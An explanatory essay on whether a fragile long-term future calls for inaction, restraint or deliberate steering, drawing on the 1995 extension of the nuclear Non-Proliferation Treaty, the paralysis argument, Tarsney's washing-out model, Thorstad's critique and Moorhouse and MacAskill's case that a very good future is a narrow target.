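# Whether a fragile long-term future calls for restraint or deliberate steering

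## What a trajectory is, and three ways to respond to a fragile one

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the most important one. Writers who take the view seriously often add that the long-run future is fragile, meaning that it could go very well or very badly and people alive now could influence which happens. They disagree about how to respond. One line of argument leads to doing as little as possible, another to delaying anything irreversible, and a third to deliberately steering events towards a better outcome.

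A decision made in New York in May 1995 illustrates the disagreement. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, by which most countries forswear nuclear arms, had been in force for 25 years, and its terms now required the parties to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), the conference president judged that a majority clearly favored permanence, and the conference adopted it without a vote. Malaysia's delegate immediately objected. He would have preferred a secret ballot, which he thought would have gone differently, and he argued that permanence left the nuclear powers free to keep their weapons. Malaysia and several other states had proposed rolling periods of 25 years instead. China's delegate welcomed permanence but denied that it gave anyone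 a perpetual right to nuclear arms. Malaysia was in the minority. Of the 116 states that spoke in the general debate, Rauf and Johnson (1995) count about 80 for indefinite extension and 10 against.

A permanent treaty protects a useful rule from later disputes, but it also protects the rule's defects. Parties to a temporary treaty can amend it at each renewal, at the risk of failing to renew it. "Indefinite" does not mean eternal, but people face the same choice over far longer timescales than the negotiators were planning for. They must decide whether to make something good permanent while they can or leave the decision to later generations.

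### Trajectories and their value

The philosopher Nick Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) introduced much of the vocabulary used to discuss the long-run future. He uses "the world's development trajectory", or just "trajectory", to mean a rough summary of how the future unfolds. He suggests picturing a collection of graphs, each with time on the horizontal axis and one large-scale variable on the vertical axis, such as how rich people are, how happy they are, or how well things are going overall. He concedes in a footnote that the future may not be determined enough for there to be a single trajectory. It would be more exact to speak of a probability distribution over possible trajectories, but he finds that phrase too cumbersome to repeat.

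Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, keeps only the graph of how good things are. The height of his curve is the value of humanity at a given moment, and the area under it is the total value of the future. Ord acknowledges that the curve represents only value, so it gives no guidance about personal freedoms or unbreakable rules. Beckstead likewise sets aside the questions of who is responsible for the future and how much the present generation must sacrifice for it. These omissions will matter because the argument for doing as little as possible starts from moral rules of this kind.

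A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the long-run future is. Beckstead distinguishes an act's effect on the trajectory from its direct benefits, such as a child regaining her sight, and from its tendency to speed up development. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so his main contribution was to make it available sooner. The United States Constitution, by contrast, is at least a candidate for a trajectory change, because a particular group of men wrote it, they could easily have written something else, and the text is now hard to change.

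An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. People could survive the second kind. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a stable global totalitarian regime from which the world never escapes. Writers differ on whether preventing an existential catastrophe counts as a trajectory change. Beckstead treats it as an extreme one, and the EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Trajectory change* follows him. Reserving the term for other changes has the advantage of giving separate names to two aims that compete for the same effort.

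To compare such aims, longtermists usually turn to expected value, which Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, describes as a probability-weighted sum: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. An imaginary case from *Beyond Existential Risk* shows the method at work. Small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone, and the chance of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would cut that chance to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making civilisation 5% worse at every later time. Let the future without such a government be worth 100 if humanity survives, and let extinction be worth 0. Then:

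- refusing the world government has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99;
- accepting it has an expected value of 1 × 95 = 95.

Refusing is the better choice on these figures, even though someone who cared only about avoiding existential catastrophe (a policy the philosopher Nick Bostrom named Maxipok) would accept. The essay assumes the figures, and with a 10% risk of extinction, accepting would be better.

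Expected value also explains why longtermists attend to very small shifts in probability. Beckstead argues that humanity has at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a further 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. Its expected duration is therefore at least 10 billion years, and removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth some 10,000 expected years of civilisation. This assumes that a long future is good in proportion to its length, and that future periods go at least as well as the present one.

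### Three claims that share a name

"The future is fragile" can mean at least three things, and each can be true while the others are false.

*Sensitivity* is the claim that small acts now produce large differences later. Weather behaves this way, and a society could in principle do the same. Suppose that in one society a missed train can change who holds office and what people believe many generations later. Suppose also that nearly all of its possible histories are about equally good, and that nothing in it ever becomes fixed, so each century is as open as the last. Small acts in that society would change almost everything about its far future but hardly affect how good that future is.

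*Narrow target* is the claim that only a small share of likely futures comes close to the best one achievable. For example, a society might have to answer many hard moral questions correctly to get anywhere near its best future. It will probably get several wrong, so its prospects are mediocre. But large social forces drive its opinions, so no single remark or vote makes much difference to those prospects. It can also always revise its answers, so it has no deadline for getting them right.

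*Lock-in* is an event that leaves much less uncertainty about how a feature of the world will turn out in the long run, where there was notable uncertainty before. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) takes this definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The feature can keep changing after lock-in. A war might settle which of two powers dominates the world, and the winner's government might go on changing for centuries, but fewer long-run outcomes would be likely after the victory than before it. Lock-in can also happen when no individual could have changed the result and the alternative would have been just as good. This would be the case if a world parliament voted by a huge margin to have everyone drive on the left for ever, and had the means to enforce it. The definition covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, so a permanent end to slavery would count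 as lock-in.

The claims can also all be true at once. Forethought uses a roulette wheel to answer people who infer from the constant upheaval of history so far that nothing will ever last. The wheel is wildly unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still settles in one slot. The same wheel can illustrate all the claims. A slight touch while the ball is running changes where it lands, and once it drops, the outcome is fixed. On a European wheel, 36 of the 37 slots would ruin a gambler who has staked everything on one number.

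Because these claims are often made together, it is easy to argue for one and then rely on another. For example, evidence that trivial events alter which people are born a century later supports sensitivity, but it doesn't show that the present is a uniquely decisive time, which would require lock-in. The dispute over the nuclear treaty was almost entirely about lock-in. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) reports that many non-nuclear states, particularly developing countries, feared an indefinite extension would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever. They could fear this without believing that a stray word from one delegate could redirect history.

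### Doing little, holding back and steering

*Inaction* means doing as little as possible so as to cause as little as possible. *Restraint* means avoiding, slowing or delaying consequential or irreversible acts. Its active form, *keeping options open*, means working to delay or prevent lock-in so that later people can choose. *Steering* means acting to make one long-run outcome more likely than another because one judges it better.

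Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) makes much the same distinction between keeping options open and steering. It counts efforts to delay events that might force civilisation onto one trajectory as keeping options open, and efforts to make that trajectory better, if such an event happens, as steering. *Beyond Existential Risk* likewise separates changing when lock-in happens from improving what gets locked in, though its first category also includes making a decision happen earlier.

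In the treaty case, staying at home might not have been a neutral choice for a delegation that wanted to do nothing. Thomas Graham, then general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had argued in the *Virginia Journal of International Law* that if the parties held no conference, or reached no agreement, the treaty would continue in force until they could agree otherwise. If he was right, a general failure to act would have produced nearly the result that the advocates of permanence were working for.

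Rolling 25-year periods look like restraint because they postpone the final commitment. Malaysia's delegate admitted, however, that they would in effect have amounted to indefinite extension, though with a legal basis for reviewing whether the nuclear powers had kept their side of the bargain. Malaysia wanted that leverage to push for disarmament. So some supporters could back the proposal to keep options open, and others to steer. The settlement was mixed too. As Kimball and Rydell describe it, the parties made the treaty permanent but attached a set of disarmament objectives and a stronger system of review conferences every five years. Canada's ambassador called this "permanence with accountability".

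Thomas Jefferson argued for temporary commitments in a September 1789 letter to James Madison. He asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, and answered that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years. Forethought quotes this answer with approval.

Restraint takes work. The non-proliferation treaty is essentially a promise to refrain from something, and upholding it requires a permanent inspectorate. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements. The board reports such breaches to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Temporary arrangements also take work. Governments founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, under interim agreements. Five years later they began negotiating definitive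 ones, which took another four years to come into force. Forethought's other proposals for delay are even more demanding. To hold off a rush for resources in space, governments might need a treaty requiring multilateral approval before anyone claims them. To slow a runaway acceleration in artificial intelligence, rival powers might have to monitor one another's computing hardware. Someone committed to inaction could do none of these things, so inaction is not a stricter kind of restraint.

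Delay has consequences even when it works as intended. Ord models the simplest version, in which all of humanity's progress is delayed by a short time d. Let v₀ be the value of a year at today's level and v₁ the value of a year at the level humanity reaches just before its end. If an outside event fixes the end date, such as the death of the sun, the delay adds a stretch at today's level and removes an equal stretch at the final level, so the total changes by about (v₀ − v₁) × d. If humanity's own development brings about the end, the end is delayed too, and the total rises by about v₀ × d. With v₀ at 1 and v₁ at 10, a one-year delay lowers the total by 9 in the first case and raises it by 1 in the second. Real delays are more complicated because they hold up some things but not others, and they may change who is in power when the postponed decision is made. Waiting is still a choice among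 futures, so anyone who recommends it should explain what would happen in the meantime.

### What needs to be settled

No sense of fragility supports a response by itself, so we have to ask which further premises each response needs. If small acts have enormous effects, small omissions presumably do too. An argument from this sensitivity to inaction therefore needs a moral premise, for instance that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and some reason to think that staying still causes less harm. An argument from sensitivity to steering needs the premise that someone can tell which small act leads to the better result. Cluelessness, which means having no adequate grounds to say whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than the alternative's, would undermine that premise.

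A narrow target seems to favour steering, since a civilisation that drifts will probably miss it. But steering helps only if people can tell roughly where the target lies and if the effects of their efforts do not wash out, meaning fade until they no longer improve the far future in expectation. If nobody yet knows where the target lies, its narrowness is instead a reason to gain time to look for it.

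The prospect of lock-in can also support either restraint or steering. It supports keeping options open if later people are likely to choose more wisely and waiting is not itself dangerous. If lock-in is coming soon and cannot be postponed, people can only influence what gets locked in. That raises the question of who has the standing to make such a choice for everyone who comes after, which no estimate of value can answer.

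## Whether small acts change the far future

The best evidence that small acts change the far future comes from reproductive biology. In *The Paralysis Argument*, the philosophers MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that almost any ordinary act may be identity-affecting, meaning that it changes which people ever exist. Their main example is driving to the supermarket to buy milk.

The driver joins the traffic and makes many strangers' journeys very slightly longer or shorter. Some of those strangers were going to conceive a child that day, and they now do so at a slightly different moment. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, so a shift of a few milliseconds will probably change which one fertilises the egg. The resulting child has different genes from the child who would otherwise have been born. MacAskill and Mogensen follow the philosopher Derek Parfit in holding that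 this makes her a different person. Everything she goes on to do follows from the trip to buy milk, including the traffic she joins and the conceptions she shifts. Parfit's view of identity is open to dispute, but the argument depends little on it, since a child with different genes will behave differently in any case.

In *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris (2020) estimate that a small act would change the identity of basically everyone alive within 100 or perhaps 200 years. Some of these new people will cause fatal car crashes, and others will take the place of people who would have caused one. MacAskill and Mogensen think a single errand may both cause and avert thousands of deaths, perhaps even millions. They base a moral case for doing as little as possible on this factual claim,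 which needs checking first.

### How many strangers it takes

In a note to the 2019 paper, MacAskill and Mogensen assume one child per lifetime and conclude that an act has probably altered a conception if it affects 700,000 person-days (a person-day is one day in one person's life). That number looks far too high. A life lasts about 30,000 days, so one child per lifetime means one conception for every 30,000 person-days, or about 23 in 700,000. MacAskill and Mogensen imply the lower figure themselves in the same note, where they say that slightly altering one person's whole life will, on average, alter one conception.

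Other versions of the calculation also disagree. In the interview, MacAskill says a life lasts 70,000 days, which is more than 190 years. In their introduction to the interview, Wiblin and Harris count two children per life, which counts each child once for each parent. They settle on 7,500 days, which is enough for half a conception on average.

If conceptions occur at random at the plain rate of one per 30,000 person-days, the chance that *n* altered person-days include at least one is 1 − e^(−n/30,000). This chance passes one half when *n* is about 21,000. A journey that alters the day of 10,000 people has a 28% chance of changing who is born from that day's conceptions alone. The correction therefore helps the argument, since the driver needs to delay far fewer strangers. The altered days also accumulate, because someone who gets home ten seconds late may start the next day slightly differently.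 The published version, Mogensen and MacAskill's *The paralysis argument* (2021), rests on the general premise that many everyday actions have major but unforeseeable long-term consequences, and that premise holds whichever of these figures is used.

### Whether this is chaos

People often call the large effects of small acts butterfly effects, a phrase from chaos theory. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described sensitive dependence on initial conditions in a simple model of a fluid heated from below. The model contains no randomness, yet two almost identical starting states lead to quite different states later. At first the gap between them typically grows exponentially, from δ to about δe^(λt) after time t, where λ is the rate at which neighbouring states separate. Better measurement therefore extends a forecast only a little. If the gap doubles every day, measuring the starting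 state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days.

The philosopher Howard Nye has used chaos theory to argue that anyone who stays alive must do some things that are likely to have butterfly effects. MacAskill and Mogensen reach a similar conclusion but call chaos a red herring, partly because sensitive dependence is not unique to chaotic systems. If two savings accounts start a pound apart and earn the same compound interest, the gap between them also grows exponentially, though the accounts are not chaotic.

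Their other reason is that chaotic systems are disordered in detail but orderly on a large scale. For example, a butterfly might change the date of a storm in London, but it will not make January warmer than July. The two states in Lorenz's model move apart, but both stay within the same bounded region, so the gap between them can never exceed the width of that region. The gap between the savings accounts has no such limit, so a chaotic system can be more robust to small disturbances than a linear one.

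It doesn't follow that human history has the same large-scale order. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney lists sensitive dependence among the reasons to doubt that anyone can predict the far future. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts declined towards chance five years out and attributed the decline to butterfly dynamics. But Tarsney points out that the experts still did significantly better than chance, so some features of society remain predictable for at least a few years. He knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

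### Different people in a similar world

The world could come to contain different people without being better or worse for it. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* makes this point with a story from the philosopher James Lenman. A bandit named Richard raids a village in southern Germany around 100 BC and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman named Angie. If Adolf Hitler descends from her, his victims are in a sense also victims of Richard's mercy.

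Shiller accepts the genealogy but doubts that the mercy made such a catastrophe more likely. Angie's descendants were no more prone to tyranny than anyone else's, and without them somebody just like Hitler might have come along. He compares the case to putting the three of diamonds on top of a pack before a fair shuffle, which does not change the probability of drawing any particular card.

His argument depends on genuine chance, for example in the way parents' chromosomes mix, so that each act leaves open a vast number of possible futures. Shiller estimates that the total value of a large human population could take about 10³¹ distinguishable levels. A shuffled pack of cards has about 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so if each order led to a different future, there would be about 10³⁶ futures for every level of value. An ordinary act rules out some futures, and unless it systematically favours certain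 kinds, those that remain resemble a huge random sample. Large random samples from the same population look alike, so the odds of a good or terrible century hardly depend on what Richard did.

Even an act that begins with a systematic tendency may lose it. Shiller imagines two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. After each heads, the next toss uses the heads-biased coin, and after each tails, it uses the tails-biased one. The chance that toss number *n* matches the bias of the starting coin is ½ + ½(0.96)ⁿ, which is 98% for the first toss, 83% for the tenth and 50.8% for the hundredth.

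This is a small example of washing out. The effect fades because every state can still be reversed. A coin with two heads would be a kind of lock-in and would stop the fading.

Shiller applies his conclusion only to routine acts and accepts that some special acts do shift the odds. If the universe is deterministic, his argument from chance fails, and Richard's mercy may have had one definite and terrible result, though Richard would still have had no reason to expect it. On some views in population ethics, who lives can also matter in itself, because benefits count for less when they go to people who would not otherwise have existed. Thorstad raises this possibility in *The scope of longtermism* but thinks such views would probably not make the long run decisive in more cases.

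### A model of washing out

Shiller does not count a shift of 10⁻²⁰ in the probability of a genocide as a massive effect. A longtermist could answer that even a tiny shift matters if enough is at stake. Tarsney examines how far that answer works for deliberate attempts to make a persistent difference. Someone making such an attempt tries to put the world into a better state, hoping it will stay there when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. A reform does little for the far future if opponents reverse it after 50 years, or if somebody else would have achieved it 50 years later. The difference must also be important, since a teapot launched into a stable orbit around the Sun might remain there for a million years without making anyone better off.

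In Tarsney's example, a philanthropist has $1 million to give away. Giving it to public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (each equivalent to one year in good health), which Tarsney counts as one unit of value. The money could instead fund research on pandemics, to raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Tarsney deliberately makes that increase small by supposing that humanity could raise the chance by one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to survival for the whole thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

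After the thousand years, some outside event may cancel the difference. If humanity survived, a later catastrophe might destroy it anyway. If it died out, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive to take its place. Tarsney assumes that such events come at a constant yearly rate r, so the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). This works like a discount rate on the far future. Suppose that humanity stays on Earth and produces v units of value a year until time T. The expected value of the research is then

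EV = p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt ≈ pv / r.

The approximation holds unless r is extremely small, since Tarsney sets T at 500 million years, roughly the earliest the brightening Sun might make Earth uninhabitable. He puts v at 600,000 units, about today's level, so pv is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. The research therefore beats public health only if r is below 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ a year. This means the difference would have to last more than 80 million years on average, a threshold Tarsney finds extremely demanding.

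The result changes if people settle other stars. Tarsney supposes that they spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and that the average star supports 300 million people. The number of stars within reach then grows roughly with the cube of time. Because ∫₀^∞ t³e^(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴, cutting r to a tenth can multiply the value of the research by as much as 10,000. The threshold rises to about 0.000135 a year, which means the difference has to last only 7,400 years or so on average. These are his results, with public health scoring 1:

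| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Research, if humanity stays on Earth | Research, if humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 47 million |

At a rate of 0.00001 with space settlement, nearly all the value arrives within the first one or two million years. Tarsney takes this as some reason for longtermists to think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions or trillions.

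Tarsney's inputs are cautious, and the Earth-bound result is very sensitive to them. If $1 million improved the odds of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system came to hold 100 times as much value as it does today, the threshold would be about 0.006 a year, which he thinks humanity could realistically meet.

### Tiny probabilities

Nobody knows the true rate of cancelling events, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for the research. Suppose space settlement has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and, if it happens, r has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being as low as one in a million. The chance of both is one in a million, but the value in that case is 47 million, so it contributes 47 units to the expected value. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that the settlers surround stars with computers running happy simulated minds raises the total above 150 billion.

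Almost all of that total comes from a scenario with a probability of about one in a trillion, and even then the philanthropist's money has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making the difference. Tarsney calls choices of this kind Pascalian, after Pascal's wager, and worries that they take expected value to fanatical extremes. The inputs are also largely guesswork. One anonymous reviewer suggested the probability of the computer scenario might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make its contribution negligible. Tarsney thinks this estimate is overconfident but admits he can't prove it.

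More optimistic readers can rely less on such remote possibilities. If the money raised the chance of survival by one in ten million, and the favourable assumptions about space were each more likely than not, spending it on public health might be better only for someone willing to ignore probabilities as high as 10⁻⁸. Tarsney concludes that the problem of prediction is serious but not fatal to longtermism. That seems a fair reading of his numbers, but his model assumes that maximising expected value is the right rule, and the small probabilities put that assumption in doubt.

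Findings about survival may not apply to other aims. Extinction is very hard to undo, whereas later generations can repeal a reform, or achieve it themselves if the present one fails. Tarsney therefore expects cancelling events to be more frequent for changes to institutions and values, which weakens the case for most trajectory changes. He also considers whether civilisation might survive but swing between good and bad conditions, which would make the expected value of ensuring its survival close to zero. He doubts this, because the good and the bad would have to balance almost exactly.

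### How many decisions the long run dominates

Few decisions resemble a choice about human survival. Thorstad thinks it is much less common than many longtermists suppose for the best option to have expected long-run benefits that exceed the expected short-run effects of every available option. Some longtermists extend their view to everyday choices. Thorstad cites Owen Cotton-Barratt's suggestion that people should choose even their dinner-table conversation to promote goals that track the value of the far future.

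Thorstad first argues that the probability of a long-run effect usually falls rapidly as the effect grows. He illustrates this with a bell curve that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation equal in value to ten lives saved. The chance of an effect worth more than 50 lives is then less than one in a million. Astronomical effects remain possible but are so improbable that they add almost nothing to the expected value. He supports the argument with the view that most acts make no large and lasting difference, and he cites evidence from persistence studies, the academic field that investigates long-lasting historical changes. He also lists washing out and people's unawareness of some of their options as further limits.

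Thorstad allows for exceptions. In the 1990s the US Congress funded the Space Guard Survey, which has since mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, at a cost of $70 million. Thorstad takes a low estimate of 10¹³ future lives and supposes that an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. He estimates that the survey cost about $7 per expected life saved.

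His stated inputs give a much higher cost per life. Such impacts happen about once in 6,000 centuries, so a century's protection would save 10¹³ × 1/6,000 × 10⁻⁶ lives, or about 1,700, even if detection always prevented extinction. That is roughly $42,000 per life. The figure is $7 only if the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact is left out. The best short-term programmes save a life for several thousand dollars, so the survey is less cost-effective on the lowest estimate of future lives. An estimate 20 times higher would reverse the result, and the estimates Thorstad cites run as high as 10⁵⁵. His exception probably stands, but it depends more on large estimates of future lives than he suggests.

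Longtermists can reply that using a bell curve assumes the conclusion. If probabilities fall more slowly than the effects grow, expected long-run value can be astronomical, as in Tarsney's model. Thorstad agrees that this is possible and does not claim that a bell curve always fits. The disagreement is therefore about how likely extremely large effects are, and there is very little evidence about that. Anyone who refuses to act on tiny probabilities has a reason to side with Thorstad in most cases.

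Longtermists can also reply by making a weaker claim. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill have defended a version of longtermism limited to the most important decisions facing humanity today, which is compatible with Thorstad's view of ordinary decisions. Or a longtermist might say that whatever is best in the short run is often nearly best in the long run. Thorstad sets that idea aside, partly because this kind of longtermism would seldom change what people should do.

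### Changing the future and predicting the change

Tarsney separates the objection that people lack the power to improve the far future from the objection that they lack the knowledge. He thinks the second is far more plausible. He imagines a person with no unusual powers except that she knows the objective chance of every outcome of every possible act. She could write a book of precise instructions for the world's key people and institutions, and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow it.

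The driver who goes out for milk can be fairly confident that her errands over the years will change who is alive two centuries from now, but she can't tell whether those changes will make the world better. Tarsney's philanthropist knows which way he is trying to push the future, but his money will almost certainly not make the difference he intends.

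## How hard a very good future is to reach

Tarsney's philanthropist wants humanity to survive, but a civilisation that survives can still turn out badly, or turn out well but fall far short of what it could have been. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that it will probably fall short unless people work hard to prevent that. They compare a very good future to a small island far out at sea. How few futures are very good is a separate question from how well people can steer towards one.

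Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, made a similar claim in his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile". He imagined a mind with almost every human value but no dislike of boredom. Such a mind might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. He concluded that human value has several dimensions, and that losing just one could make the future worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that ordinary people who are free, rich and contented could make mistakes that lose nearly as much of the future's value.

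### Measuring a future

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "best feasible" if it is at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. They give it a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. They define the values in between using gambles, so a future is worth 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great" and one worth more than 0.9 a "eutopia".

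They count the target as narrow if fewer than about 1% of futures would be mostly great, assuming that humanity survives and that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever it turns out to be. Their claim therefore leaves open how well people would do if they tried harder.

If extinction is worth 0, the best feasible future 1, and a wonderful future only 0.4, then a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than a certainty of the wonderful future. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit this is hard to believe. They add that someone could rate the gamble more highly and still think it wrong to take such a risk on other people's behalf.

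### Multiplying and adding

A future could lose most of its value if that value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are ten independent factors and a society achieves 80% of the best possible score on each. Its future is then worth 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of the best total. It would need about 93% on every factor to reach half of the best total, and about 99% to reach nine tenths.

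A single large failure can do as much damage as many small ones. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, lists six scores, five of them 87% or higher and one of them 3%. Their average is 78%, but their product is 2%. Similarly, a person with good health, close friends and plenty of money may still have a poor life overall because of severe depression.

If the factors add instead, a mostly-great future is much easier to reach. A society that scores 80% on ten equally important factors gets 80% of the best total, and failing completely on one factor would reduce its total by only a tenth. Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model has five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When the factors multiply, the average future scores about 0.03 and a best feasible one about 0.64, so a mostly-great future needs at least half that, or 0.32. Only about 0.6% of futures score that highly.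 When the model averages the same five factors, about 62% of futures are mostly great.

The share of futures that are mostly great also depends on whether the five factors are independent. If they multiply but always rise and fall together, the share is about 13%. Some correlation seems likely, since a society that thinks carefully about one moral question will probably think carefully about others.

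We can't tell from the model whether value is a product. The number of people and the quality of their lives plausibly multiply, because a huge population adds nothing if its lives are worthless. Great art and unspoilt wilderness seem more like separate values that add up. A realistic account would probably combine multiplication and addition, and a very good future would be hard to reach if even a few of the multiplied factors were easy to get badly wrong.

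### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill test their claim on "common-sense utopia", a future that seems close to ideal. In it, a hundred billion people at a time live on Earth or elsewhere, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't hurt others. They can choose from many cultures, and they bargain instead of fighting. Science advances safely, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

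Someone who mainly wants people to live as they choose might think that wealth and freedom will achieve most of this without much further effort. That could be true even though the world is far from ideal today. MacAskill imagines a person whose life is satisfying apart from chronic pain. When doctors first discover a cure, her life is still far from ideal, but it could easily become almost ideal.

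Yet common-sense utopia could contain a large moral error that its inhabitants never notice, such as having the wrong population size. On the total view in population ethics, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a society confined to one solar system forgoes nearly all the wellbeing that the universe could support. Its inhabitants wouldn't notice, because a larger population wouldn't make them any happier. On a critical-level view, only wellbeing above a certain threshold counts in a life's favour, so filling the galaxies with mildly pleasant lives could make things worse.

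The treatment of digital beings is another problem. The description rules out most of their suffering, but it allows people to own them. If owning a being with moral status is wrong in itself, a society with billions of contented digital servants is doing something terrible. But if digital beings had full rights, they could multiply quickly, become a large majority of voters and run society, which would be a catastrophe if human values have special importance. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that there is often no safe option that would satisfy most reasonable moral views.

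Philosophers disagree even about what wellbeing is. Hedonists think that only the quality of conscious experience matters, while objective-list theorists also value things like knowledge and friendship. The two usually agree today about how to help someone, because health and money help with nearly everything either side values. But they would disagree sharply about what a civilisation able to design new minds should do. A hedonist might want to fill it with permanently blissful machines, in which an objective-list theorist might see almost nothing of value.

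History gives some reason to expect errors of this kind. Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or did something comparably bad, and often even the victims didn't see it as wrong. Many moral outlooks today also imply that a catastrophe is under way. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and advocates for animals to the tens of billions kept in misery on farms. These groups disagree, so they can't all be right, but it is hard to find a moral outlook that implies the world is doing well.

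Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that utopia seems close because people tend to think one more improvement would make their lives almost perfect, then raise their standards once they have it. This is weak evidence that utopia is farther away than it seems, because people who get used to good things may be underrating them.

In a common-sense utopia, people have already corrected the errors that are easiest to recognise, so they would disagree about whether any remaining feature is an error. Whether such a utopia falls far short of the best future depends on which theory of value is true.

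### Theories that make the target narrow

On some theories, such as total utilitarianism, value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use. On these linear theories, very few possible futures count as very good. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

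A civilisation would also have to use its resources in nearly the best way, and the best uses may be far better than the rest. Bertrand Russell wrote that love had brought him such ecstasy that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

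*Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill co-wrote, is more cautious. Perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. In informal polls, people generally refused an even chance of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. The essay also warns against arguing that, because most possible uses of resources are worthless, most of the likely uses are too. For example, General Motors makes working cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is one. Moorhouse and MacAskill can accept all this, since they need only the weaker claim that few likely uses are even half as efficient as the best. That claim seems plausible, though there is little evidence for it.

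A serious problem with linear theories is that they rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. This is the kind of fanaticism that worried Tarsney. A natural way to avoid it is to suppose that value is bounded, so that additional good things matter less and less as the total approaches a ceiling.

A ceiling on the value of the whole universe doesn't make the target any wider. Suppose that other civilisations, perhaps far beyond the reach of telescopes, have already produced an amount of good B, that humanity adds x, and that f is the curve that flattens towards the ceiling. If x is tiny compared with B, humanity's contribution is

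f(B + x) − f(B) ≈ f′(B) × x,

which is again proportional to x. To widen the target, the ceiling has to apply to the difference humanity makes, and it has to be low enough to reach.

The result then depends on how the theory counts bad things. Separate accounting applies the curve to the goods and the bads separately, then subtracts the result for the bads from the result for the goods. Joint accounting subtracts the bads from the goods first, then applies the curve. To see how much this matters, let one unit of good be the amount in common-sense utopia, let one unit of bad be just enough to cancel it, and let f(x) = 1 − e^(−x). Humanity could reach roughly 10²² stars, and each can support one unit of good or bad.

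| Future | Value, separate accounting | Value, joint accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia at one star | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10²² stars, all good | 1 | 1 |
| 10²² stars, one of them bad | 0.37 | 1 |
| 10²² stars, 1% of them bad | 0 | 1 |
| A million galaxies of good, a million equally bad, and one common-sense utopia | 0 | 0.63 |

With separate accounting, a mostly great future is hard to reach because it has to be almost perfectly free of bad things. One bad star in 10²² is enough to rule it out. In proportion, that is like a world with $400 trillion of wealth spending four millionths of a cent on something bad.

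Joint accounting makes a very good future easier to reach, but it has odd results of its own. In the last row, removing one small utopia from two million galaxies would lower the value of the future from 0.63 to zero. Very bad futures raise another problem. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, even a minute chance of a universe full of suffering could outweigh all the good that humanity might do, and extinction would look attractive. If there is a limit, adding vast amounts of suffering to a world already close to it could make that world almost no worse.

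Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, on most plausible moral theories, only a narrow range of futures would be very good. They argue for this largely by ruling out other theories, but the ones that remain also have ugly consequences. They also consider only theories that can rank any two prospects, which MacAskill acknowledges is a very substantive assumption.

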